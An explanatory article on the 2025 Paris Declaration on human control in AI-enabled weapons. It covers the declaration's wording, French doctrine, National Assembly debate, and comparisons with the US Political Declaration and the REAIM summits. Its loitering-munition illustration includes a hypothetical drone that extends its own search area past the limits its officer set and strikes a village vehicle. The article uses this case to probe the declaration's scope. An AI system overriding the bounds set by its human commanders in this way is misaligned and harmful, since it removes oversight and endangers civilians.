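# The Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems (2025)

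## What the declaration is and which states support it

The Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems is a short, non-binding text on military artificial intelligence. France promoted it and published it on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its supporters promise not to let an autonomous weapon system make life-and-death decisions while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Such a chain consists of identifiable people who order, supervise and answer for the use of force. Between 26 and about 30 states support the declaration, most of them European. A separate document from November 2026 has a similar name but covers frontier AI models. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*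 (2026).

### Autonomous weapons, the law of war and political promises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* (Peys, 2025) explains that after a person activates the system, it starts a strike by itself when information its sensors collect from the surroundings fits a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the attack. For example, a commander who sends such a weapon to hunt tanks has decided that it may hit anything matching the profile of a tank, but which vehicle it hits, and what is next to that vehicle at the time, depend on what passes in front of the sensors.

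So even here, a human is involved at the start. Most of the diplomatic argument is about how much that person must be able to foresee, and whether anyone must be able to step in afterwards. In a joint call, the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that must not be crossed. They also warned that governments may go to war more readily if these weapons seem to lower the risk to their own soldiers and to civilians.

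A decision-support system is software that helps people plan an operation or choose targets but does not itself fire. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis among its uses. They write that diplomats began to take a wider interest in such uses in 2023, after talks on military AI had dealt mainly with autonomous weapons for most of a decade. The French armed forces are developing a fairly mild example, "Oreille d'or", which sorts large quantities of acoustic data so that trained listeners can spend their time on the signals that need their skill. France described it to the UN in 2025 in *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*.

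In practice, there can be little difference between an autonomous weapon and decision-support software. If an officer approves every target a program proposes, within seconds and with no means of checking, the officer has still formally made the decision and the program still counts as decision support. The core promise of the Paris Declaration covers weapons that attack by themselves, but not software that recommends targets to a person.

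International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to both. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker must tell combatants from civilians and may aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to limit incidental harm, for instance by getting up-to-date information or choosing a different weapon. France adds military necessity to these principles in its UN submission.

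Human Rights Watch (2024) considers it highly uncertain that autonomous weapons can follow these rules. It argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires human judgment in each case. It also argues that when a weapon does something unlawful that its operator could not foresee or control, convicting the operator would be legally difficult and perhaps unjust, leaving it unclear who should be held responsible for the deaths.

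France is much more hopeful than Human Rights Watch that AI can help armies comply with the law. In its submission, France argues that processing large amounts of data could make it easier to distinguish combatants from others, and that AI could improve the methods armies use to estimate collateral damage and give commanders a wider choice of means, including non-lethal ones. The two positions are partly compatible, because France mostly describes software that informs a commander, while Human Rights Watch is writing about weapons that strike without one. France also holds that human control is indispensable for legal compliance and that the operator or commander must be able to check a system's results and discard them.

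The Paris Declaration is a political declaration, a public commitment by states that creates no legal obligation. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an analysis of the earlier US-led text of 2023, notes that such a declaration does not "add to or alter" the obligations of the states that support it. The same is true of the Paris text. A state that broke this commitment would break the law only if the same act violated a rule that already bound it.

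Those existing rules are substantial and apply independently of the Paris Declaration. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which France cites, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Commanders can also be personally liable for serious violations.

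Others can hold a government to the wording of a political declaration, and French members of parliament have done so with this one. In July 2026, *Amendement N°AE2* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026) proposed adding a reference to the Paris Declaration to a draft resolution that called for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and deputies adopted the amendment. Its sponsors, from the left-wing group La France insoumise, argued that the government's promise needed to become more precise and have practical effects, including safeguards from the design of the algorithms onwards.

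### How the text came out of the AI Action Summit

France held the AI Action Summit with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. It followed the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and a second meeting in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the organisers wanted to move beyond the catastrophic risks of the most advanced systems and give more room to practical benefits, access and sustainability. They also replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the name. Many people who worked on those risks were disappointed, partly because the programme gave AI companies no clear occasion to report on the safety commitments they had made in Seoul. Critics of the earlier focus welcomed the attention to energy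 use and bias.

The AI Action Summit's main product was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It covers digital divides, openness and trust, market concentration, jobs, the environment and international coordination, and it records that nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI. An opening note limits the Statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the earlier summits. The Statement never mentions weapons, and its body mentions humanitarian law only once, in a long list of matters for global reflection.

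Any commitment on weapons therefore had to go into a separate document, and France already had a position to put in it. In a 2024 submission to the UN, France had argued for prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons that could not offer lasting assurance of compliance with humanitarian law, and it included "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" in that category. Governments that endorse the Paris Declaration adopt a softer version of much the same position, since a promise not to authorise something falls short of a legal prohibition.

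France was also trying to get AI into its forces faster. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), dated four weeks before the summit, traces a defence AI strategy that began in 2019. The ministry developed the strategy further in an instruction of January 2024, and a dedicated agency, AMIAD, followed in May of that year. The opinion ties research in this field to French sovereignty and independence. The declaration ruled out only weapons completely outside human control. That left ample room for the French programme, which probably made the declaration easier for Paris to sponsor.

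The summit also had a military side event, a series of conferences on defence AI called the Military Talks. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces announced the series on 3 February in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025). The talks took place at the École Militaire on the afternoon of 10 February, while the main summit was at the Grand Palais. The ministry's English press invitation, *AI Action Summit, the Ministry of the Armed Forces and defence stakeholders* (2025), listed discussions of AI on the battlefield and of how to build models that still work where computing power and energy are short. Other sessions dealt with the risks of military AI at a time of geopolitical competition.

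Sofia Romansky, an analyst at HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, was on one of the panels. According to her, the Talks brought together military practitioners, industry and civil society, and together with the declaration they broke with the practice of leaving military AI out of these summits. She was less impressed by the content of the documents, observing that neither the civil Statement nor the Paris Declaration establishes concrete and immediate governance measures.

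### How many states support it

Counts of the declaration's supporters differ. Just after the summit, Romansky put the number of co-signers at 26 and described them as "primarily European". Later in 2025, France told the UN that 28 countries supported the declaration. In July 2026, Saintoul and colleagues wrote of France and "une trentaine d'autres pays" (about thirty other countries).

The differing totals most obviously suggest that support grew slowly, which is plausible for the rise from 26 to 28. France wrote its submission for a report that the UN secretary-general published on 5 June 2025, so the figure of 28 probably dates from that spring, and two states may have joined in the weeks after the summit. But "co-signed by 26" might exclude France as the sponsor while "28 countries" includes it, in which case only one state joined. The amendment's "une trentaine" ("about thirty") is a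 round number that could describe 27 or 28 other countries, so it is even weaker evidence of growth and does not show that any state joined after the spring of 2025. All three accounts give totals without names, so it is not possible to tell from them which states joined later.

If the first 26 co-signers were "primarily" European, at least one came from elsewhere, so they cannot have included all 27 European Union member states, even if France is added to the 26. The civil Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, by contrast, lists the European Commission together with "the 27 member states". At least one EU government seems to have found it harder to promise human control over weapons than to endorse the Statement, or perhaps it just needed more time to clear the declaration with its defence ministry.

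The French Ministry for the Armed Forces expected 92 nations at the Paris summit, and fewer than a third of them backed the declaration.

### Who stayed out, and what governments said

For most major military powers, the evidence of absence is indirect, because a total does not show which governments are missing. Russia is the clearest case, because the organisers did not invite it to the summit. Since the 26 supporters are "primarily European", it would be surprising if they included more than one or two of the United States, China, India, Israel and South Korea. The description is much weaker evidence about the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Türkiye, because an analyst might count any of them as European. HCSS does not report any government's reasons for declining the Paris Declaration. Romansky offers only a general explanation for the summit's results, that geopolitics and the calculations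 states make because of it still drive the direction of AI governance.

The civil Statement has a list of signatories, which looks quite different from the Paris Declaration's support. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day. The Élysée, the French president's office, said that more could still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and Bruun and colleagues later put the total at 62 states plus the African Union and the EU. Even at 58, the Statement had about twice as many supporters as the Paris Declaration. The signatories named by the AI Action Summit include China, India, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel or Türkiye.

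The British and American refusals to sign the Statement drew the most attention, and at first neither government explained its decision. Tech Monitor then reported a British spokesperson as saying that the Statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The second complaint is a little odd, since the Statement excluded military uses, although national security covers more than weapons. The United Kingdom did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so its refusal to sign the Statement is poor evidence of its view of the separate text on weapons.

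The American position has to be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could hold back AI. Bruun and colleagues report that observers attributed the refusal directly to the new administration's preference for deregulation, but this is an interpretation, and the United States did not give it as a reason. Some commentators suspected that the United Kingdom was following the United States, or that it disliked the move away from safety in a summit series it had founded. Bruun and colleagues record no explanation for Israel or Türkiye.

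Observers also commented on China's signature, mostly as a sign that Beijing wanted a larger part in AI governance, and they said the same of India, which was to host the next summit. Neither signature has any bearing on weapons, because the note at the head of the Statement meant that a government could sign it without making any commitment on military AI. About thirty more states signed the Statement than the Paris Declaration, so many governments must have signed the Statement without making one.

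## What the signatories promise, clause by clause

French officials and deputies have quoted two commitments from the Paris Declaration, one on autonomous weapons and a broader one on military AI in general. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025), the rest of the text recalls commitments under international humanitarian law and promotes principles for the responsible use of AI. The statement put the number of endorsing countries at 27 on 26 February.

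The wording comes from two French documents. France repeated the narrow commitment in its 2025 submission to the UN, and Saintoul and other deputies quoted both commitments in their amendment of July 2026. In the narrow one, translated from the French, signatories promise not to authorise a life-and-death decision by an autonomous weapon system "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The amendment has "never" where the submission has "not".

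### The central promise, word by word

The verb "authorise" suggests that the promise concerns the use of a weapon. A government authorises a decision by sending the weapon out, or by issuing rules that let its commanders do so. The promise does not mention the separate acts of building such a weapon, storing it or selling it abroad. Diplomats name such acts when they want to cover them. For example, the European Union statement describes a possible ban under which states would commit "not to develop, produce or use" weapons that cannot comply with international law.

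France probably reads the declaration as allowing it to study a weapon that it has promised not to use. It told the UN that research should go ahead without overly broad prohibitions set in advance, because protecting its forces means knowing what adversaries might use, including devices that France would refuse to use itself. The declaration could also be read more strictly, so that a ministry authorises what a weapon will do when it orders or licenses the export of one that can operate only outside human control.

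"Life and death" excludes attacks in which nobody is likely to die, such as shooting down an incoming missile. This exclusion matters in practice because some air-defence systems have long had highly automated modes, as the deputy Pierre Pribetich notes in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires européennes* (2026), a report for a committee of the French National Assembly. He explains that the threat leaves very little time to react. A weapon that targets vehicles is harder to classify. Its software may identify only a tank, but tanks have crews, and it would be perverse to call the strike an attack on equipment. A sensible test would be whether the people who launch the weapon can expect deaths, including those of bystanders, but the promise contains no such test. Taken literally, it does not cover serious injury either. Humanitarian law is broader. In France's account, the same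 legal regime applies to any AI technology that armed forces use to injure, kill, damage or neutralise people or objects.

The word "completely" narrows the promise more than any other. Specialists often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who takes part in the decision, a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that can act by itself, and a human "out of the loop", who has no role while the system carries out its mission. The promise plainly covers only the last case. An operator who watches thirty munitions on a screen and can abort each one has some control over the group, though perhaps very little over any one munition, and the wording requires only some control. If pressing the launch button also counts as control, hardly any weapon is completely outside human control.

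The promise therefore needs a minimum level of control but does not state one. Pribetich lists factors a minimum could take into account: how much information the operator has, whether the operator can really interrupt or change what the weapon is doing, how much time the operator has to do so, and how predictable the weapon's behaviour is.

The "and" between control and command is also ambiguous. The promise could rule out only weapons that lack both, or any weapon that lacks either one. When an army launches a weapon, an officer has nearly always given the order and can answer for it, so under the first reading the promise covers almost nothing that an organised army would do on purpose.

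The stricter interpretation fits France's submission better. France cites the promise under a heading on the need for AI to be subject to appropriate human control and a responsible chain of command, and it treats human control as indispensable in its own right for obeying the law. The version quoted by Saintoul and colleagues is confusing, because in their French the weapon operates outside human control and "sous" (under) a responsible chain of command. Read literally, that would forbid uncontrolled weapons that have a commander but not those that have none. Nobody can have intended this, so it is probably a slip. Still, nothing in the promise's wording would prevent a government from adopting the weaker interpretation.

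### Human responsibility for all military AI

In the wider commitment, the signatories promise that humans will remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI applications in the military domain. This covers decision-support software, which the central promise does not, and expressly covers development. But it is weaker than the central promise, because a person can be responsible for an outcome without having had much control over it. An officer who approves a list of targets without checking any of them still meets the commitment, provided that the officer answers for the result.

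The declaration also leaves open which humans are responsible. Pribetich writes that when a partly automated decision goes wrong, the candidates include programmers, manufacturers, military authorities, operators, political leaders and the state itself, and that with so many, nobody in particular may end up responsible. France has an answer for its own forces. It calls human responsibility a principle that allows no exceptions, and it wants armies to formally record who is responsible for command, control and execution, whatever functions the AI performs. It also says the duties of those who develop, program, buy and deploy a system must be clearly defined. France's position is much more precise than the declaration, but the other signatories have not committed to it.

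In HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, Romansky argued that governments should put such principles into practice by deciding who is responsible, in what contexts and to what effect. A duty to report or a system of inspection would be the kind of concrete measure she found missing from the declaration. Compliance would still be hard to verify, because a software setting that outsiders cannot see may determine whether a munition waits for human approval.

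Neither commitment defines its terms. The declaration's title refers to "AI-enabled" weapons and the central promise to autonomous ones, and the two groups are not the same. Pribetich points out that even mines and booby traps are autonomous in a minimal sense, since a passing target sets them off with no human involved at that moment. The signatories presumably did not intend the promise to cover landmines.

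### The French doctrine behind the wording

French doctrine helps explain the phrase "completely outside human control". In April 2021, France's standing Defence Ethics Committee issued an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. The committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France rejects, from partially autonomous ones, which France accepts under conditions.

According to Pribetich's summary of the French approach, France rejects a weapon if it takes over the lethal decision and can either change the terms of its own use or act without human validation. France accepts a partially autonomous weapon if it works within a strictly defined framework, in situations its users planned for, and a human makes the final decision to engage. France therefore objects to autonomy in the decision to use lethal force, not to autonomy as such.

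The Paris Declaration keeps this idea but lowers the standard. A weapon is unacceptable under the doctrine if human validation is absent, but under the declaration only if human control is completely absent. During the committee's debate in June 2026, Aurélien Saintoul, the lead sponsor of the later amendment, said that French doctrine guarantees a "human in the loop" for every weapon system in the French forces. He asked why France did not work to make that rule general. If he described the doctrine correctly, France asked its partners for less than it asks of its own forces. The whole explanation may be that a looser promise is easier for two dozen other governments to accept.

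### An illustration: forty minutes over a search area

A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. Suppose an officer sends one to search a set stretch of farmland for 40 minutes, looking for crewed self-propelled guns.

In the simplest version, the munition sends an operator an image of each possible target and waits for approval to strike. The promise does not forbid this, even if the operator has only three seconds to judge a blurred image. By the usual definition, the munition is not an autonomous weapon, because a human intervenes before each attack.

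Now suppose that the munition attacks by itself unless the operator aborts. This is an autonomous weapon, and if the operator is distracted for a moment, people die without anyone having decided to kill them. The declaration still permits it, because a weapon that someone can stop is not completely outside human control. French doctrine seems stricter, since it reserves the final decision to engage for a human. To allow this weapon under that doctrine, one would have to argue that choosing not to abort counts as making that decision.

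In the third version, the enemy jams the radio link after ten minutes. The munition carries on searching and strikes a vehicle of a type that the officer approved before launch. By then nobody can call it back or see that a bus has stopped next to the target. The only remaining control is the area, time limit and target type that the officer set in advance. The promise allows the strike if such limits count as human control, but not if control means being able to step in, because nobody could do so after the link failed. The wording supports either reading. If the officer knew that jamming was likely and that the munition had a setting to make it give up when it lost contact, leaving that setting off comes close to authorising whatever happened next.

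In the last case, the munition finds nothing, infers that the guns have moved east, extends its own search to a village eight kilometres away and hits a vehicle there. If nobody can recall it, this is the only one of the four cases that the promise clearly forbids, at least on the stricter interpretation of "and", because the operator cannot intervene and the munition has discarded the limits that the officer set. The officer must also have known at launch that it could do this, since otherwise the wider search would be a malfunction that nobody authorised. French doctrine would rule out the munition even with a working link, because it changed the terms of its own use. Under the declaration, it would be unclear whether the munition was forbidden if the operator could still abort the attack.

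### Flexible control and the objection to thresholds

France defends leaving the amount of control unspecified. Its UN submission says appropriate control depends on the operator's fatigue, stress and skill, how transparent the system is, and how complicated and fast-changing the surroundings are. The intensity of the fighting also affects how much a commander delegates. France concludes that the technology should, where necessary, let commanders and their delegates vary the autonomy of certain functions. It also warns that control that hampers a system would remove the benefit of having it.

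This argument has some merit. An exhausted operator who approves forty strikes an hour may exercise less judgment than a rested one who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes and then leaves it alone. A rule requiring human approval of every strike would favour the first operator. France also combines flexibility with safeguards. It wants developers to test and validate systems for defined uses, and people to be trained to notice when an AI function has degraded or been corrupted and to take over. It also wants legal reviews repeated during a weapon's life, particularly when new components could significantly change its effects.

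This adjustability worries Pribetich. He argues that a legal or technical threshold gives states a reason to build weapons just below it and to keep the ability to switch quickly to greater autonomy, which they would be sure to do in a war. He compares this with nuclear threshold rules, though he grants that the analogy is imperfect. He is criticizing the French distinction between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons, but the objection applies more strongly to the Paris Declaration, which sets its threshold at a higher level of autonomy.

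Repeated legal reviews answer only part of the objection. They should catch a software upgrade that makes a weapon more autonomous. But if the weapon had a more autonomous mode from the start, reviewers would have approved that mode in the first review. A commander who switched to it in wartime would be varying autonomy much as France says commanders should be able to. The central promise would not limit that choice unless it removed human control altogether.

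Pribetich also objects that an operator's approval can become a formality for a decision the software has largely prepared. As algorithms take over more of the analysis and the time to react shrinks, operators understand less about how a recommendation was produced. He infers this from the opacity and speed of the systems, without measurements of how operators behave. France shares some of the concern, warning that dependence on technology can lead people to shed responsibility, but it trusts training more than Pribetich does.

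Pribetich argues that control must be real, not merely formal, and that it must belong to identifiable people rather than be spread across a long chain of decisions. He admits that diplomats have not yet defined this kind of control well enough, so his standard is also vague. But it would require a state to show that its control was real, whereas under the Paris Declaration a critic has to show that there was none at all. According to his report, weapons that are autonomous in the strict sense are still few, and experts dispute whether any are in operational use. If so, the promise restricts its signatories little for now.

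### What the National Assembly did with it

Pribetich's report accompanied a draft resolution, which the European affairs committee adopted on 17 June 2026. Speakers from the radical left to the far-right Rassemblement national all opposed leaving lethal decisions to machines and differed mainly over diplomacy. The Rassemblement national wanted France to lead negotiations instead of working through a common European position. Saintoul accused the government of hypocrisy for trying to confine the subject to the UN's weapons convention in Geneva, which makes decisions by consensus. Constance Le Grip, of the centrist group Ensemble pour la République, supported the aim but proposed amendments to protect research and to restate the French distinction between the two kinds of weapon.

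The committee's text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d’un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026), makes that distinction. Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes systems with autonomous functions under human control, whose regulated use "reste envisageable" (remains conceivable). Otherwise, it goes well beyond the Paris Declaration. It supports a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, calls on the government to promote opening negotiations in Geneva in November 2026, and calls for an international conference of like-minded states. It also treats France's existing commitments as requiring "effective" human control over every decision to use lethal force, a much stricter standard than control that is not completely absent.

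This version of the resolution cited the 2021 ethics opinion and several UN and European resolutions, but not the Paris Declaration, although France had sponsored the declaration 16 months earlier. The amendment by Saintoul and colleagues added a line citing it to the list of texts that the resolution takes into account, but did not change the requests to the government. The resolution went to a committee vote on 15 July. A European resolution of this sort expresses the Assembly's opinion and does not bind the government.

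In their explanatory note, the sponsors of the Assemblée nationale text described the declaration as a commitment never to use lethal autonomous weapon systems. The sentence they then quoted is narrower, since it would allow such a weapon wherever some human control remained. They suggested that treaty negotiations, which they thought might begin at the end of 2026, could make the commitment more precise. Their text ends with a request that the government publicly clarify the French position on autonomy in lethal weapons.

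## How it compares with the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration

Two voluntary initiatives on military AI were already under way when France published the Paris Declaration. One is REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. The other is the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the US Political Declaration), the first version of which American diplomats presented at the Hague summit. Both deal with military AI in general, and each had, at its peak, about twice as many supporters as the Paris text.

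### The US Political Declaration

The 16 February 2023 version of the US Political Declaration listed twelve sets of best practices. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, it offered other countries principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. It aimed to reduce the risks of military AI without prohibiting it, an approach that Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, called "responsible speed". More than eight months later, the United States had not announced any endorsements by other states.

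Campaigners for a treaty disliked the US Political Declaration from the start. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest any state had proposed in the UN discussions. Michael Klare, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), thought the principles commendable but pointed out that a state could endorse and then violate them with impunity. His objection applies equally to the Paris Declaration.

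The State Department released a revised text in November 2023, this time with support from other countries. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November, and 45 countries had joined by the middle of the month. Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that they included France, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

The revised text has ten measures. Endorsing states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI lawful, and senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems. Developers should build each system for explicit, well-defined uses, document the work so that defence staff can audit it, and test the system throughout its life. People who use a system or approve its use should be trained well enough to know its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of accepting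 a machine's output without thinking. States should also have safeguards against unintended behaviour, such as a way to switch off a deployed system.

Most of the US Political Declaration is good engineering and management practice, and it applies to far more than weapons. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop it, and the military lawyer Chris Jenks write in their Lieber Institute commentary that it covers software for payroll, recruitment and promotion. They add that its audits are internal, so it gives nobody outside a country's defence establishment a right to examine that country's systems.

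The revision also dropped two passages about people. One, in the February version, called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, which the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described as a key proposal. CNAS, a Washington think tank, regretted the removal in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) but did not say why the passage was removed. It urged the United States to "push for consensus" on the nuclear norms, which may mean that some governments would not have signed if the clause had stayed in.

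Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) reported that the February version had also included "appropriate levels of human judgment". The November text has no equivalent standard for weapons. The closest is an introductory line on accountability, under which armed forces should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The Paris Declaration uses almost the same phrase, "responsible chain of command".

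### Directive 3000.09 and the present US administration

The standard in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Ashton Carter issued the directive as deputy defence secretary in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon updated it three weeks before the summit in The Hague. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. But Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

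Judgment is a different standard from control. An officer can exercise judgment once, before launch, by studying the area and deciding that the weapon will probably behave lawfully there, and then lose all contact with it. Control more naturally means that someone can still affect what happens after launch. A weapon that nobody can recall might therefore pass an American review and still break the Paris promise, if limits set before launch do not count as control. The American standard is no more precise than the Paris one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the word "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition.

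According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a memorandum from President Trump dated 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted one of the memorandum's aims, which is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat, demanded to know how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians while revising the policy so quickly. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic. The Arms Control Association reports that the company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

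The Pentagon said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's process for approving weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment standard into law and spell out part of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets. The bill would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. These requirements are much more exact than anything in the Paris Declaration, although the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

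The US Political Declaration's standing under the present administration is unclear. Under President Biden, the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a first plenary meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states, by then 54, planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. DefenseScoop (2024) reported close to 60 backers that October. If the new directive weakens the senior reviews, the United States will have trouble showing that it still meets the Declaration's measure on senior oversight, because Steene and Jenks give those reviews as the example of good practice.

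### REAIM from The Hague to A Coruña

Governments lead the REAIM summits, but companies, academics and civil society also take part. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) contrasts REAIM's general objectives with the American wish to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail".

At The Hague in February 2023, 57 governments agreed on a "call to action". They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. The signatories promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. This required very little change from anyone, which probably helps explain why the United States and China both agreed to it.

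China dropped out of the group of endorsing countries at the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Nearly 100 countries took part, and around 60, including the United States, endorsed the "Blueprint for Action". SpaceWar's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes its clause on maintaining human control and involvement in actions "concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States thus accepted wording similar to what it had removed from its own declaration ten months earlier.

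REAIM's expert body, the Global Commission, published its report *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The commission emphasised building responsibility into military AI from the start, matching governance to the level of risk, and maintaining oversight and accountability throughout a system's life. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, governments took note of the recommendations, which in diplomatic usage does not mean accepting them. But they took up the report's main idea by inviting states to apply a "responsible by design" approach from the earliest planning to the retirement of a system.

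That invitation is in *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document of REAIM (2026), which is much more practical than a call for dialogue. It recommends that states carry out legal reviews and risk assessments, keep audit trails, and set up ways to report incidents and learn from them. Personnel should have structured time to become familiar with a system before they use it in operations. Each government might appoint a responsible AI officer or similar contact point. Suggested measures between governments include exchanging information on how they review weapons, visiting each other's facilities, and arranging crisis communications to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

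*Pathways to Action* takes a flexible approach to human control. It says that decision-support systems should support, not replace, human judgement, and that the degree of human involvement should depend on the context, the system's function, and human factors such as training and fatigue. France had made nearly the same argument to the UN the year before. The signatories also want clear chains of command so that individuals remain responsible for operations. They did not rule out any type of weapon or repeat the nuclear clause from Seoul.

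Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed at the time, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, gives two reasons why countries hesitated. Attendees and delegates said some countries were wary of joint texts because of tension between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about how that relationship would develop. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

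Support later grew. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states, including 22 of the 27 EU members. The five EU members not on the list are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. This is speculation, but they may have been especially reluctant to sign something the United States had declined, because all five are in NATO and four border Russia.

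### The prisoner's dilemma argument

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters at the summit that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries stay free. He said that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

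Testing takes time, but armies have a selfish reason to do it, since a weapon that malfunctions or hits its own side is no advantage. Limits on autonomy are harder to justify by self-interest. When jamming cuts the link to a drone, the side that lets the drone attack anyway may win engagements that a more careful opponent loses.

The Paris promise restricts so little that it hardly affects that choice. Governments should give up little by signing it, so fear of falling behind is a poor explanation for staying out. A government might still worry that a narrow promise would lead to pressure for a stricter one. A voluntary text cannot remove the dilemma for limits that do require governments to give something up, because compliance is so hard to verify.

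### The texts side by side

| | Paris Declaration | US Political Declaration | REAIM call to action | REAIM Blueprint for Action | REAIM Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | February 2023, revised November 2023 | February 2023 | September 2024 | February 2026 |
| Sponsor or host | France | United States | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea | Spain |
| Scope | AI-enabled weapons, with a broader promise on military AI | All military AI, including office software | Military AI in general | Military AI in general | Military AI in general |
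| Core commitment on human control | No life-and-death decision by an autonomous weapon completely outside human control | Accountable use within a human chain of command; no set level of control | General; states invited to develop their own principles | Human control over nuclear weapons use | "Appropriate" human involvement; software should not replace human judgement |
| Follow-up | No concrete governance measures | Plenary meeting, three working groups, publication of information on implementation | Further summits | Further summits | Further summits, voluntary exchanges and visits |
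| Supporters | 26 to about 30 | Close to 60 by October 2024 | 57 | Around 60 | 35 at the summit, later 45 |
| United States | Probably not | Yes; present standing unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Probably not | No | Yes | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

France's support for the Seoul text is an inference from its support for the REAIM texts before and after it.

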